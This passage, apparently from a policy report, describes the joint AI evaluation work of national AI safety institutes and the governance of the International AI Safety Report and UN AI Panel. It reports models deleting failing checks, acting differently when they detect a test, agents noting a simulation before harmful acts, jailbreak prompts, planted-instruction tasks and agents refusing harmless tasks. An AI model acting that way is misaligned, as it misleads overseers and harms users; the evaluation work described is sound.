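Singapore took on the question of how to test whole systems. Most research has tested models alone, although the product around a model can fail in its own ways. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that invents a refund policy. If the system can also act, it might pay out the wrong refund, or claim to have paid one when it has not. A general knowledge benchmark would not catch these failures. The institute therefore advises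 evaluators to identify the risks of the particular product, copy its real tools and filters in an isolated test environment, and write tasks that resemble what its users do. It also advises them to check the steps the system took as well as the final answer.

The Singaporean institute acknowledges that the more closely a test fits one product, the harder it is to compare the result with a test of another. A hospital may learn exactly what it needs to know about its own system from such a test, but a government that wants to know which of two models is safer learns little. The institute suggests shared reporting standards as a partial solution but considers the problem unsolved.

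A post like this has only the authority of the institute that wrote it. Other members can use it, ignore it or argue with it before anything becomes joint guidance. This is a sensible way to divide the work among ten offices of very different sizes, because a small institute can contribute a careful paper on one subject without running a large testing programme.

### The first guidance document

*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers automated evaluations of large language models, in which a program, often another language model, scores the answers. The Network's members wrote it for third-party evaluators who use existing tests and may be new to the work. Australia's institute contributed less than a year after the government announced the institute, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources'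 *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026).

An evaluator should first decide why the test is needed, then define exactly what it should measure, and then check that the questions do measure it, a property called construct validity. A multiple-choice biology exam, for instance, may test what a model remembers but not whether it could guide someone through a laboratory procedure. The evaluator should also check whether the questions were in the model's training data, and whether they have become so easy that all the best models get nearly full marks.

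Members say that, for results to be comparable, evaluators should score every model's answers with the same criteria and the same grader. The instructions and settings used to produce those answers may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best, because a prompt that suits one model may confuse another. This is reasonable, but two evaluators can both follow the guidance, put in different amounts of effort and publish different scores for the same model.

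**Capability elicitation.** The most specific advice concerns how to search for good prompts and settings without fooling oneself. Evaluators should divide the test questions into separate sets:

- a few questions, perhaps two to five, for getting to know how the model behaves
- about 70 to 80 per cent for trying out prompts and settings
- about 20 to 30 per cent that nobody looks at until the final run

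Only the final set should count towards the published score. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts, and the model gets half the questions right on average with any of them. On 100 questions, luck typically moves a score by about five percentage points, so the best of the 20 scores will probably be near 59 per cent, even though the model is no better. If the evaluator then runs the winning prompt on new questions, the score should fall back to about 50 per cent. The members call failing to separate the questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

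The separation makes the published score fairer but less precise. If a benchmark has 200 questions and the evaluator keeps 50 for the final run, a score of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 points. Running each question several times reduces the variation in the model's answers, but it cannot make up for having so few questions. The members say that the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the number of questions usually matters more, so an evaluator with a small benchmark should be cautious about using them.

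**Running and tracking the test.** Evaluators should begin with small runs to find mistakes before paying for a full one. They should keep complete logs of the model's answers and the grader's decisions, and record the model version, the settings, the code version and the company that served the model. The company matters because two companies can offer the same model with different abilities, for example if one stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory.

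The members suggest checking for a degraded model by running it on the small exploratory set and comparing the results with the developer's published scores. This is a weak check because the set has only five questions. A model whose true score had fallen from 80 to 50 per cent would still get at least four right almost one time in five. Evaluators who suspect a problem would do better to use part of the larger tuning set.

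A high score does not always mean the model solved the task. The model may have found the answers online, or deleted a check that its program was failing. Models also sometimes behave differently when they detect a test, and evaluators should report any sign of this. A model that does not mention the test may still have recognised it. To find errors, the members recommend reading transcripts, especially of failed or odd runs. When there are too many to read, another model can search them, but people should first check a sample of its judgements.

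The Network's *Best Practice* leaves out attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and studies of whether a model helps people do something they could not otherwise do. It also omits most of what is special about testing AI agents, although much of the concern in 2026 was about agents. The members reasoned that new evaluators would probably start with automated tests, and that they could cover other kinds later. That is reasonable for a first document, but the omitted tests are among those that matter most for judging danger.

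It also does not cover how to interpret a result, although the members' mission statement had made shared approaches to interpretation one of their four priorities. Two institutes can now follow the same method, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model is too dangerous to release. Adan and colleagues had advised the Network not to address how much risk is acceptable, because that is a question of values. But interpreting a score also raises many technical questions that institutes are well placed to work on, such as how well success in a simulated network predicts success against a real one.

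### The American draft behind the guidance

Much of the guidance is based on NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models that NIST released in early 2026. The members describe their document as a complement to the draft. They take their three principles of test design (comparability, realism and cost control) from it and repeatedly refer readers to it for more detail. Their main addition is advice for third-party evaluators, especially on elicitation, where they draw on a protocol from the British institute. Singapore's guide to testing applications provides further details, and the members recommend both British and Singaporean testing software.

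So the joint method largely combines what three members had already written. This saved time and helps developers, since a company that follows the American draft will find little in the international guidance that contradicts it. But the members who arrive with a finished text have the most influence over the result. The United States no longer chairs the Network, yet its draft gave the guidance much of its structure. Relying on a draft is also risky, because NIST can revise it after public comment without asking the other nine members.

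The guidance is voluntary, and the Network does not inspect evaluators. The guidance's influence will depend on whether governments and companies ask evaluators to follow it when they pay for a test.

In Seoul the members chose AI agents as the focus of their next work on good practice. Some have also worked in pairs. The Singaporean and Korean institutes have tested agents together. The Japanese and Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop, with 30 participants, on 8 and 9 October 2026 (春夏冬, 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*). Small meetings like this are easier to arrange than a gathering of ten, and two institutes can try out a method before they propose it to the rest.

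### The route to formal standards

A recommendation from ten institutes does not make a practice an international standard. Formal standards for AI come mainly from SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The committee has led this work since 2017, according to ANSI's *US Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). Its procedures give standards wide recognition but take time, and AI models change within months. Adan and colleagues saw the Network as a place where governments' experts could reach agreement sooner and then pass the result on.

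Kristina Fort, one of the researchers who had compared the first institutes, proposed three models of cooperation on standards in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards for Frontier AI Safety* (2024). The models differ mainly in who takes part. In the first, the countries that had signed the Seoul declaration would work among themselves. In the second, they would also work with China, and the United States would have a central role. The third would be open to every country. Fort thought all three could run at once, with the institutes keeping them consistent.

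A group of like-minded countries can move fastest and share more, but it leaves out China. A group with China would include the other main developer of advanced AI. A global process would give every country a reason to accept the outcome, but it is likely to be the slowest.

Since 2024 most of the progress has been among the like-minded countries. The July guidance came from a group that closely resembles the Seoul signatories. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that the United States lead work on technical standards for frontier AI and suggested the network of safety institutes as one way to do it, according to *핀란드 등 20개국, AI 통제 글로벌 감독 체계 촉구* in the South Korean newspaper 세계일보. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reported that Singapore's digital minister found it "encouraging" that the company had singled out her country's institute. Developers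 have their own reasons to prefer a single set of standards, but so do small countries that cannot write their own.

The clearest path into the formal system, however, starts in one country, the United States, where NIST has assigned a group in its renamed consortium to prepare "zero drafts", versions of standards that are as complete as possible before they enter the formal process. These will cover how to test whether an AI system meets its design requirements and is good enough for its intended use. The British institute is also due to publish details of international standards. If the two institutes prepare their texts separately, the Network would be the natural place to find conflicts between them.

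European law offers a shorter way for a method to gain force, because the AI Office can take one into account before it has gone through ISO. The EU's code of practice already requires developers who sign it to show that their evaluations are valid and reproducible, as the Network's members note in their guidance. A procedure the Network agrees on could therefore begin to affect American companies through the EU, as CSIS expected.

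Fort's other two models have made less progress. OpenAI welcomed the prospect of talks between the United States and China on the subject, but China is still not a member of the Network. The same month, more than 20 leaders signed a statement calling for common standards and asking UN members to consider an international institution to set them and verify compliance. The signatories included Network members Canada, Australia and Singapore. The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, did not sign.

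## What did the joint tests find?

The Network's members have published three joint testing exercises, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. They learned that small choices by a tester can change a model's score by several percentage points, and that AI models often misjudge other models' answers, especially in languages other than English. They did not try to determine whether any particular model was safe to release.

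| | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore and Japan; United Kingdom for cybersecurity | Singapore for fraud and data leaks; United Kingdom for cybersecurity |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B for the safeguard tests | Two unnamed models in each part |
| Test material | Three public benchmarks | Up to 699 prompts per language on safeguards | 156 tasks per language on fraud and leaks; 119 hacking challenges |
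| Languages | 14, on one benchmark | 10 | 9, for fraud and leaks |
| Scoring | Comparison with known answers | One AI judge, checked by people | Two AI judges, checked by people; for hacking, whether the agent found a hidden text |

### The pilot

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise as a trial in October and November 2024, with some input from the other members. Their report, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, covers one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could already download. Staff met every week and used three public benchmarks:

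- GSM8K, a set of word problems in school mathematics
- SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which the text does not answer some of the questions, so a model that invents an answer loses marks
- MMMLU, which the American institute used to compare the model's abilities in 14 languages

The members used GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 to practise testing a model together, though they knew these benchmarks were probably too easy to tell good models apart. An easy test suits that purpose because an unexpectedly low score is more likely to come from the test than from the model.

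### How three teams got different scores

On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight solved problems before each question and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight problems, but the American institute reported that the model got 96.4 per cent of the answers right, while the Singaporean institute at first got 89.9 per cent.

The teams shared their code and logs, read the model's answers together and found two causes. Their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and the teams set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning.

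Suppose the right answer is 18. A model that reasons step by step may write a paragraph that ends "so she earns $18 a day", and the scoring program has to pick out the number. A program that accepts only a bare "18" on the last line will mark this wrong. If the length limit cuts the model off halfway through its working, the program will find no answer or will take a number from an earlier step. The model's arithmetic may be correct in all these cases.

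After the teams corrected the differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 per cent. The benchmark's public test set has 1,319 questions, so about 80 of the marks had depended on the testers' software. The British score was 94.8 per cent, 1.6 points below the American one. That gap is about twice the two institutes' combined margin of error, so it is probably not just luck. The British institute seems to have used different worked examples, which may explain the gap.

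On SQuAD2.0, the institutes gave the model different amounts of help on purpose.

| Institute | Solved examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| United States | None | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |

The score, called F1, measures how closely the words of the model's answer match those of the correct answer. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the model's words that appear in the correct answer, and recall, the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave. If a model gives a correct two-word answer plus two extra words, its recall is 100 per cent, its precision is 50 per cent and its F1 score is 67.

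The American team spent longer on its instructions and scored 9.4 points higher than the British team with the same model. Neither team had made a mistake this time. The British score is closer to ordinary use, and the American score is closer to the model's best performance. If a government had set 80 as its threshold for concern, only the American score would have exceeded it. The members found it more informative to report a range of scores from different methods than to pick one.

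On MMMLU, the model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. But the American institute had written its examples of step-by-step reasoning in English for every language, so the test may have caused part of the difference. The members concluded that they needed native speakers.

The GSM8K discrepancy also led one researcher outside the Network to run a larger experiment on six models, described in *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*. The researcher concluded that the benchmarks had worse problems than the agent software under test.

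### Safeguards in ten languages

For the next exercise, the members used their own native speakers. They presented the first results at the Paris summit in February 2025, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The members tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. They called the models A and B in the results and didn't reveal which was which.

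The full set had 699 prompts. Of these, 251 were attempts at jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and 148 were about private or sensitive information. Another 100 each covered violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property violations. Some languages had only part of the set. Canada, for example, translated about 150 prompts into Cantonese.

Singapore's institute ran the tests in all ten languages on its own software. A third AI model then judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning it was relevant and did not help anyone do harm. Staff from the institutes also labelled the answers in their own languages, and their labels replaced the AI's where the two disagreed.

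On average, 85.1 per cent of Model A's answers and 73.7 per cent of Model B's were acceptable. The safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, but results in every other language were within roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the English result. The safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking prompts, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of the models responded acceptably to only about half of them. To the testers' surprise, both models protected privacy less well in English than in several other languages.

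With almost 700 prompts, chance would rarely produce a ten-point gap between two languages. A bigger worry is that each language had its own translators and small group of annotators, so a strict Japanese annotator could make the Japanese safeguards look weak. Vij and colleagues checked the cases where a model passed in one language and failed in another, and found that in over 80 per cent the answers themselves differed. That makes the general pattern believable, though perhaps not the exact order of the languages.

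The AI judge disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15.0 per cent of the Telugu ones. The disagreement rate was above 5 per cent in six of the ten languages. Most often, the judge accepted an answer too readily because it contained a warning. For example, one prompt was about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model explained what state the hair had to be in and recommended seeing a lawyer. The judge accepted this answer because of the warning, but the annotator rejected it because the details would help the user run the test.

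Automatic scoring can therefore make a model look safer than it is. An institute that tests only in English may not notice how often this happens in other languages.

Even a good translation sometimes changed the meaning of a test. One prompt concerned the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian annotators judged answers by Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired in 2016, so the request was no longer harmful. The members concluded that testers should adapt prompts to each country's law and culture.

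The exercise had other limits. The results come from a single run in each language, though the testers repeated the English test three times and the Japanese one twice and found little change. They also merged the models' standing instructions with the jailbreak prompts into one message, which made it harder for a model to separate trusted instructions from untrusted ones. Two models are too few to represent the industry.

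The exercise also had a cybersecurity part, which the British institute led and ran. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that France contributed one of its internal benchmarks, and Japan and South Korea translated test material.

### Agents, fraud and leaks

The third exercise tested AI agents, which are models that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out a task in several steps. All nine members other than the United States took part. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) names Singapore and Britain as the leads, though the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources also lists Japan.

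Singapore's part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testers used 156 tasks in English and translated them into eight other languages, together with 132 simulated tools. The tasks came in three kinds:

- The user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport. The agent should refuse.
- The user asks for something harmless, but a file that the agent reads contains a planted instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent should ignore the instruction and finish the job.
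- The user asks for something harmless that could easily go wrong, such as posting a set of messages when one of them contains a password. The agent should leave out the password or ask the user first.

Model A, the larger of the two, passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average, and Model B passed 23 per cent. These rates are far below those for conversation in the previous exercise, and Seah and colleagues thought that agents might be harder to make safe. But the two exercises used different models, tasks and scoring, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

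The pass rate of 23 per cent reflects competence as well as safety. The other 77 per cent of cases include some in which the agent did no harm but refused a harmless task or could not work its tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks. The French institute found the combined rate extremely difficult to interpret. A government would learn much more from separate rates for the three kinds of task.

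Both models did worse overall in Farsi than in English, but they were better at resisting planted instructions. The Canadian institute, which analysed the Farsi tests, suspected that the models were too poor at following instructions in Farsi to carry out the attack, rather than more careful. It found many more failed attempts to use tools in Farsi. If the institute is right, the models will become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language, which a government could not have learned from the score alone.

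**More disagreement about scores.** This time, two AI judges scored the agents' work. One judge's scores differed from the human annotators' in 15 to 36 per cent of cases, depending on the language, and the other's in 23 to 41 per cent. The judges did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. They had to assess a whole chain of actions rather than a single answer, and sometimes misidentified the purpose of the task. For example, when a user asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, the judges classified the request as harmless.

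The human annotators did not always agree either. Some forced every case into a pass or a fail, while others often marked cases as impossible to assess. They also differed over whether an agent could send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Model A's English pass rate is 57 per cent in the Farsi analysis and 60 per cent in the French one, perhaps because the two institutes treated unclear cases differently.

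The tests had practical weaknesses too. With 156 tasks, a difference of two percentage points is only about three tasks, and the main results come from a single run. Some of the simulated tools did not behave like real ones. A few agents mentioned that they seemed to be in a simulation before they did something harmful, so they might have behaved differently with a real bank account.

### Agents and hacking

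Britain's part of the exercise measured how well agents could hack and which test settings affected the result. The British institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the tests, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse them. The United States did not take part, but the others used software from CAISI, the American institute, for one of the two benchmarks.

In each challenge, the agent had to find a hidden piece of text, for instance by breaking a code. The Intercode benchmark has 79 challenges, and Cybench has 40 much harder ones. The testers gave two openly available models, E and F, ten attempts at each challenge. All three institutes began with the same set-up and then changed one setting at a time.

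In the comparison of different instructions, Model E succeeded in 67.5 per cent of its attempts on Intercode and 10.5 per cent on Cybench. Model F succeeded in 56.5 per cent and 8.2 per cent. The choice of benchmark affected the success rate more than anything else the testers changed, so saying that a model "can hack" means little without naming the benchmark.

Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode challenges in some attempts but not in others, and Model E did the same on 39. If each of these challenges had been tried only once, the result would have depended partly on luck. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five may be enough for tests like these. The fraud tests ran each task only once, which is another reason not to rely on small differences in their results.

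**Instructions and tools.** Extra instructions to reason step by step did not help, and neither model's overall result changed significantly when testers removed one of its tools. The agents usually found another way to do what the tool did, for example by starting Python from the command line, so the testers had not tested what happens when an agent really lacks a tool.

The agents could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) on each attempt. Model E reached this limit in about 81 per cent of its failures on Cybench, but it solved hardly any more challenges when the testers doubled the limit. It had mostly been repeating itself. Seah and colleagues recommend setting the limit just above the point where extra tokens stop helping, and warn that stronger models may need more.

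**Temperature** controls how random a model's choice of words is. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E tried more than twice as many different actions on Intercode, but its average score fell by 39 per cent. Model F's results changed much less. The testers had restricted Model F, but not Model E, to the 64 most likely tokens at each step, so the same temperature affected the two models differently. Two institutes that report the same temperature could easily overlook this second setting and be unable to explain why their scores differ.

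In their closing recommendations, Seah and colleagues mistakenly name Model F as the one that got worse at high temperatures. Their detailed results show that it was Model E, so the recommendations are worth checking against the rest of the report.

Faults in the Intercode test caused some of the agents' failures. One challenge told the agent to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. In another, the agents could not download a file they needed, and both models failed all ten times. A search of the Intercode records found signs of such faults in 40 per cent of Model F's failures and 13 per cent of Model E's. The agents could often have found another way, so the faults did not cause all of these failures. But the scores probably understate what the models could do, and in a hacking test that is more dangerous than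 overstating it.

### What the members changed

The members improved their methods from one exercise to the next. In the pilot, each institute set up its own test, and the teams had to work out afterwards why their scores differed. For the language tests, Singapore ran everything on one platform and gave the other institutes a common guide for labelling answers and a program for calculating the results. Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin with the same settings on slightly different computing set-ups, to see whether the difference in set-up affected the results.

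By the time of the hacking tests, the members could again let three institutes run models and still keep track of the differences, because each had started from the same baseline result. This design is much better because when one institute then changes the temperature, everyone knows why its score changes.

The members also changed how they used AI judges. The languages exercise had one judge, and the annotators complained that its verdicts might influence them. For the agent tests, Singapore used two judges and put their verdicts on a separate sheet. The Network's July 2026 guidance includes several of the same lessons.

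There has been less progress in sharing out the work. Adan and colleagues recorded what every institute did in the three exercises and found that the lead institutes always ran the models too. At first, Kenya only labelled and analysed answers in Kiswahili. For the agent exercise it wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and scored them by its own rules. Canada, a much richer country, is not recorded as running a model in any of the exercises either. The reports do not show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models, so this does not prove that anyone excluded them.

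Letting the best-equipped institute run every test is efficient and keeps the settings the same. But it gives the other members little practice in running tests, and they cannot easily discover faults in the leader's software. Participants in the pilot found Singapore's scoring problem only because two other institutes had run the same test themselves. Similarly, when the AI judges performed poorly in Kiswahili, the Kenyan staff were well placed to notice the errors but did not control the judge.

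### What the exercises were for

Institutes may test a model together to compare their methods and learn why their scores differ, to see whether a second team can repeat a finding, or to judge whether the model is safe enough for some use. That judgment requires both a good test and a decision about how much risk is acceptable.

All three exercises served mainly to compare methods, as the members openly said. The members repeated some tests, as in the pilot's mathematics problems and the Japanese and Australian reruns. But they did not try to reproduce a worrying result that one institute had already published. CAISI's finding about DeepSeek's agents would be a good candidate for this, but it came out after the last exercise.

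The members did not judge any model's safety in these exercises, and they set no pass mark. The pilot's report named the model tested, but the scores were for mathematics, reading and languages. In the two later exercises, the members either withheld the models' names or did not match them to the results. Nobody could use the 46 per cent pass rate to decide whether to buy a particular product.

A critic could fairly object that the joint tests had no effect on any release, because Llama, Mistral Large and Gemma were already public and a developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. Adan and colleagues make a similar point about African evaluation projects, whose evidence arrived only after developers had made their decisions.

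The best reply is that institutes need comparable methods first. Three of the most capable institutes got scores that differed by more than six points on school mathematics because of their software. If the same fault had affected a test of whether an unreleased model could help someone make a weapon, a government might have wrongly concluded that the model could not. Public models were also the right choice for finding such faults, because members can share every log without a developer's permission.

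This reply is convincing for the pilot, but less so for the later exercises. Safety testing can start before method work is finished. In the month of the pilot, *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) reported that the American and British institutes had also tested an Anthropic model together. The two institutes could improve their methods with the whole Network and still test a developer's model as a pair.

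Lessons about method also go out of date. The advice on token limits, for example, comes from tests of models that solved only about a tenth of the Cybench challenges, and stronger agents may benefit from much longer attempts. The members would need to repeat such tests regularly to keep their advice current.

Adan and colleagues looked for every joint exercise that the Network had published by October 2026 and found none after July 2025. The papers by Vij, Seah and their colleagues are dated January 2026, but they describe the 2025 tests. The Network therefore seems to have published three exercises in eight months and then none for the next fifteen. During those fifteen months, it wrote its guidance and chose agents as its next subject.

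## How do the international bodies assess research they did not do?

The Safety Report and the UN Panel assess published evidence without repeating the tests behind it. How much to trust their assessments therefore depends on who picks the evidence, who comments on the drafts and who settles the final wording.

### Who writes the Safety Report

Britain, as host of the Bletchley summit, commissioned Yoshua Bengio to deliver the Safety Report, according to the UK government (2025). An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), followed in February 2026.

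More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Two lead writers and three chapter leads directed the drafting under Bengio. Most of the writers work at universities, think tanks or non-profits, and none lists a large AI developer as an employer. Another 24 people, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu, are senior advisers.

Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel, to which twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one member (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Some governments chose officials and others chose academics. Canada's nominee in 2025 was its chief science adviser, and Brazil's was a professor in São Paulo (member list, UK government, *International AI Safety Report*). The nominees advise Bengio on the drafts and then promote the findings in their own countries.

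The 2026 edition of the Safety Report lists nominees from nine of the Network's ten members, all but the United States. It also lists one from China, which does not belong to the Network. Researchers from Stanford, Harvard and Princeton were still among the writers, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta commented on a draft. Without an American nominee, the report probably loses some political backing in Washington but little knowledge.

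The nominees only advise. Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the Chair has the final decision on the scope, the choice of writers and the content, including the wording, so no government can veto a sentence. If members of the advisory panel disagree about a draft, he and the secretariat first look for consensus. If they find none, he decides, and members who still object can add their view in a footnote or an appendix.

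Those rules applied to the first report and were due for review before any later one. The 2026 edition describes a slightly more collective arrangement, in which the writers "jointly had full discretion" over the content under Bengio's leadership, though he still has ultimate responsibility. The report also follows the original principle of making no specific policy recommendations.

### A narrower subject and faster updates

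The 2026 edition covers fewer subjects than the 2025 one, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. It concentrates on "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of what AI can do, such as the loss of human control and help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also covers effects on jobs and on people's autonomy.

Bengio gives two reasons for the narrower scope in his foreword: careful analysis is especially useful at the frontier, where uncertainty is high, and a narrower report would complement the UN Panel's work. This seems a sensible choice for a team that has to cover a fast-moving field every year, but governments that worry mainly about discrimination now need another source.

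Even a yearly report soon goes out of date. Within months of the first edition, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, announced a shorter "Key Update" on recent developments. A second update, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), appeared on 25 November 2025 and covered technical safeguards and risk management. Bengio and his colleagues promised to keep the main report's standards, though a shorter cycle presumably gives reviewers less time.

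### A secretariat inside a national institute

The British government helps produce the Safety Report as well as sponsoring it. Nine of the 14 people in the 2026 secretariat work for the AI Security Institute, and the other five work for Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. The British Crown owns the copyright, although anyone can reuse the text under an open licence. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology also has a contract with Mila to deliver the 2025/2026 report, so it pays for at least part of the work.

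In January 2025 the UK government agreed with the participating countries to provide the secretariat until they chose a suitable long-term home for it. A year later it was still in the institute, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

The secretariat's influence goes beyond administration. Under the 2024 rules, it advises the Chair on whom to appoint as writers, helps to form the advisory panel, collates the panel's comments and coordinates the edits that follow. It also advises him on how to make the text suitable for policymakers.

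This gives the institute a conflict of interest. It publishes evaluations that the writers may want to cite, and its own employees sort the comments on drafts that discuss such work. Even without intending any bias, people who work among evaluators may find evaluations more important than, say, court records of harm. The British government could also weaken the Safety Report by cutting its funding, without asking for any changes to the text.

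There are safeguards against interference. Bengio, who is not a British official, makes the final decisions. The writers are named and could complain publicly if somebody altered their findings. Nominees from 28 other countries see a near-final draft, and some of those countries' governments, such as China's, would have good reason to object to a British slant.

These safeguards work best when someone changes a sentence, because a writer or a nominee would notice. They work less well when a topic never reaches the outline or nobody suggests a critic as a writer. The 2024 principles call for an open process, but they do not oblige the secretariat to publish the comments on drafts and the writers' replies. Publishing them would take little effort, would let outsiders check the process, and could begin before a new host is found.

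### How the UN chose its panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (resolution 79/325, 2025) requires the UN Panel to synthesise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The Panel must submit one summary report a year to the Assembly and can add thematic briefs when it thinks they are necessary.

The United Nations' *FAQ* describes how the 40 members got their seats:

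1. From 25 September to 31 October 2025, anyone could respond to an open call. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied.
2. The Secretary-General picked 40 names for their expertise, with an eye to the mix of disciplines, regions and genders. He also had to give "due consideration" to candidates whom governments had nominated.
3. The General Assembly appointed the 40 in February 2026, for three years.

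No more than two members of the UN Panel can share a nationality or an affiliation, and none can be a UN employee. The United States and China each have two members. Governments had a say in who was appointed, but members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government.

The resolution also requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. Bengio therefore leads both international assessments, and two of the Safety Report's senior advisers, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, also sit on the UN Panel.

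Candidates for the UN Panel had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so. The resolution does not require these disclosures to be published, but it does require donations to the Panel to be public.

In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists its donors so far as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and a private foundation, the Omidyar Network Fund. The UN's digital technology office coordinates the secretariat, and three people from the United Nations University help with editing and drafting but answer to the Panel's members on content. The UN does not review or approve the findings. Because the Panel has several donors, no single government has as much financial leverage over it as Britain has over the Safety Report.

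### What the UN Panel may not do

The UN Panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Members can describe a problem and the evidence on possible responses, but should not tell governments which response to choose. For example, they can report that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, but they shouldn't demand that every country require tests in its own languages.

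The mandate excludes all military AI, so the preliminary report leaves out autonomous weapons. It also excludes military misuse of chemical and biological technology, but it does discuss the danger of misuse by criminals and other non-state groups.

The exclusion probably made it easier for every country to accept the resolution. But an agent that can break into a hospital's network for a criminal could do the same for an army. Members can assess the published evidence on that ability, but not its military use, which may be the use that worries defence ministries most.

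### The Global Dialogue and the first report

The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days where governments, companies, researchers and civil society discuss how to cooperate on AI. The Dialogue cannot make rules. Each meeting has two co-chairs, again one from a developed country and one from a developing country, who choose the main topics and write a summary. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the second is due in New York in May 2027.

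The UN Panel presents its annual report at the Dialogue, so all governments start from the same evidence. This helps small countries most, because they have no institute to brief them. Governments cannot edit the Panel's conclusions, but they can influence what it studies next. Its co-chairs hear views in the General Assembly up to twice a year, and its members plan to take account of what the Dialogue discusses. In the preliminary report, the members also say they are ready "to take on new tasks as set by Member States".

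Governments will also decide whether the UN Panel and the Dialogue continue. The General Assembly can reconsider the terms of reference of both at its 82nd session, which begins in 2027. Before then, the co-chairs of the New York Dialogue will consult governments to find points of agreement on AI governance. A body that depends on governments for its renewal has some reason to avoid displeasing them, regardless of the rules about instructions.

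The UN Panel's members had to work fast to be ready for Geneva. They met in person once, for three days, and held more than 60 virtual meetings. The UN had planned for a first annual report in July. The text published on 1 July was "preliminary", and the members intend to update it. In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), the Secretary-General introduced the panel as the first global, fully independent scientific body of its kind.

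The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* covers seven domains, including the science of AI, the economy, human rights and child safety, according to its web page. It finds that developers largely design the safety tests of their own models, and that government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. It also finds that most governments, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

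The members also acknowledged what they could not conclude. They found that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but could not establish how large the danger is. They counted over 40 types of governance instrument and found little evidence on whether these work. Governments can use these gaps to see where their own research funding might help.

The review was too short to catch several duplicates among the 386 references, including one OECD report on education that appears three times. The duplicates do not affect the findings.

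The members of the UN's AI panel plan to publish thematic briefs between annual reports. Possible subjects include child safety, the environment, financial markets and whether governance instruments work. Oweke points out in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that these briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. He negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries before he joined the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Since governments could not agree on detailed rules, the members have to write their own procedures for drafting and review, and the reliability of the briefs will depend on those procedures.

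### How a claim gets into a report

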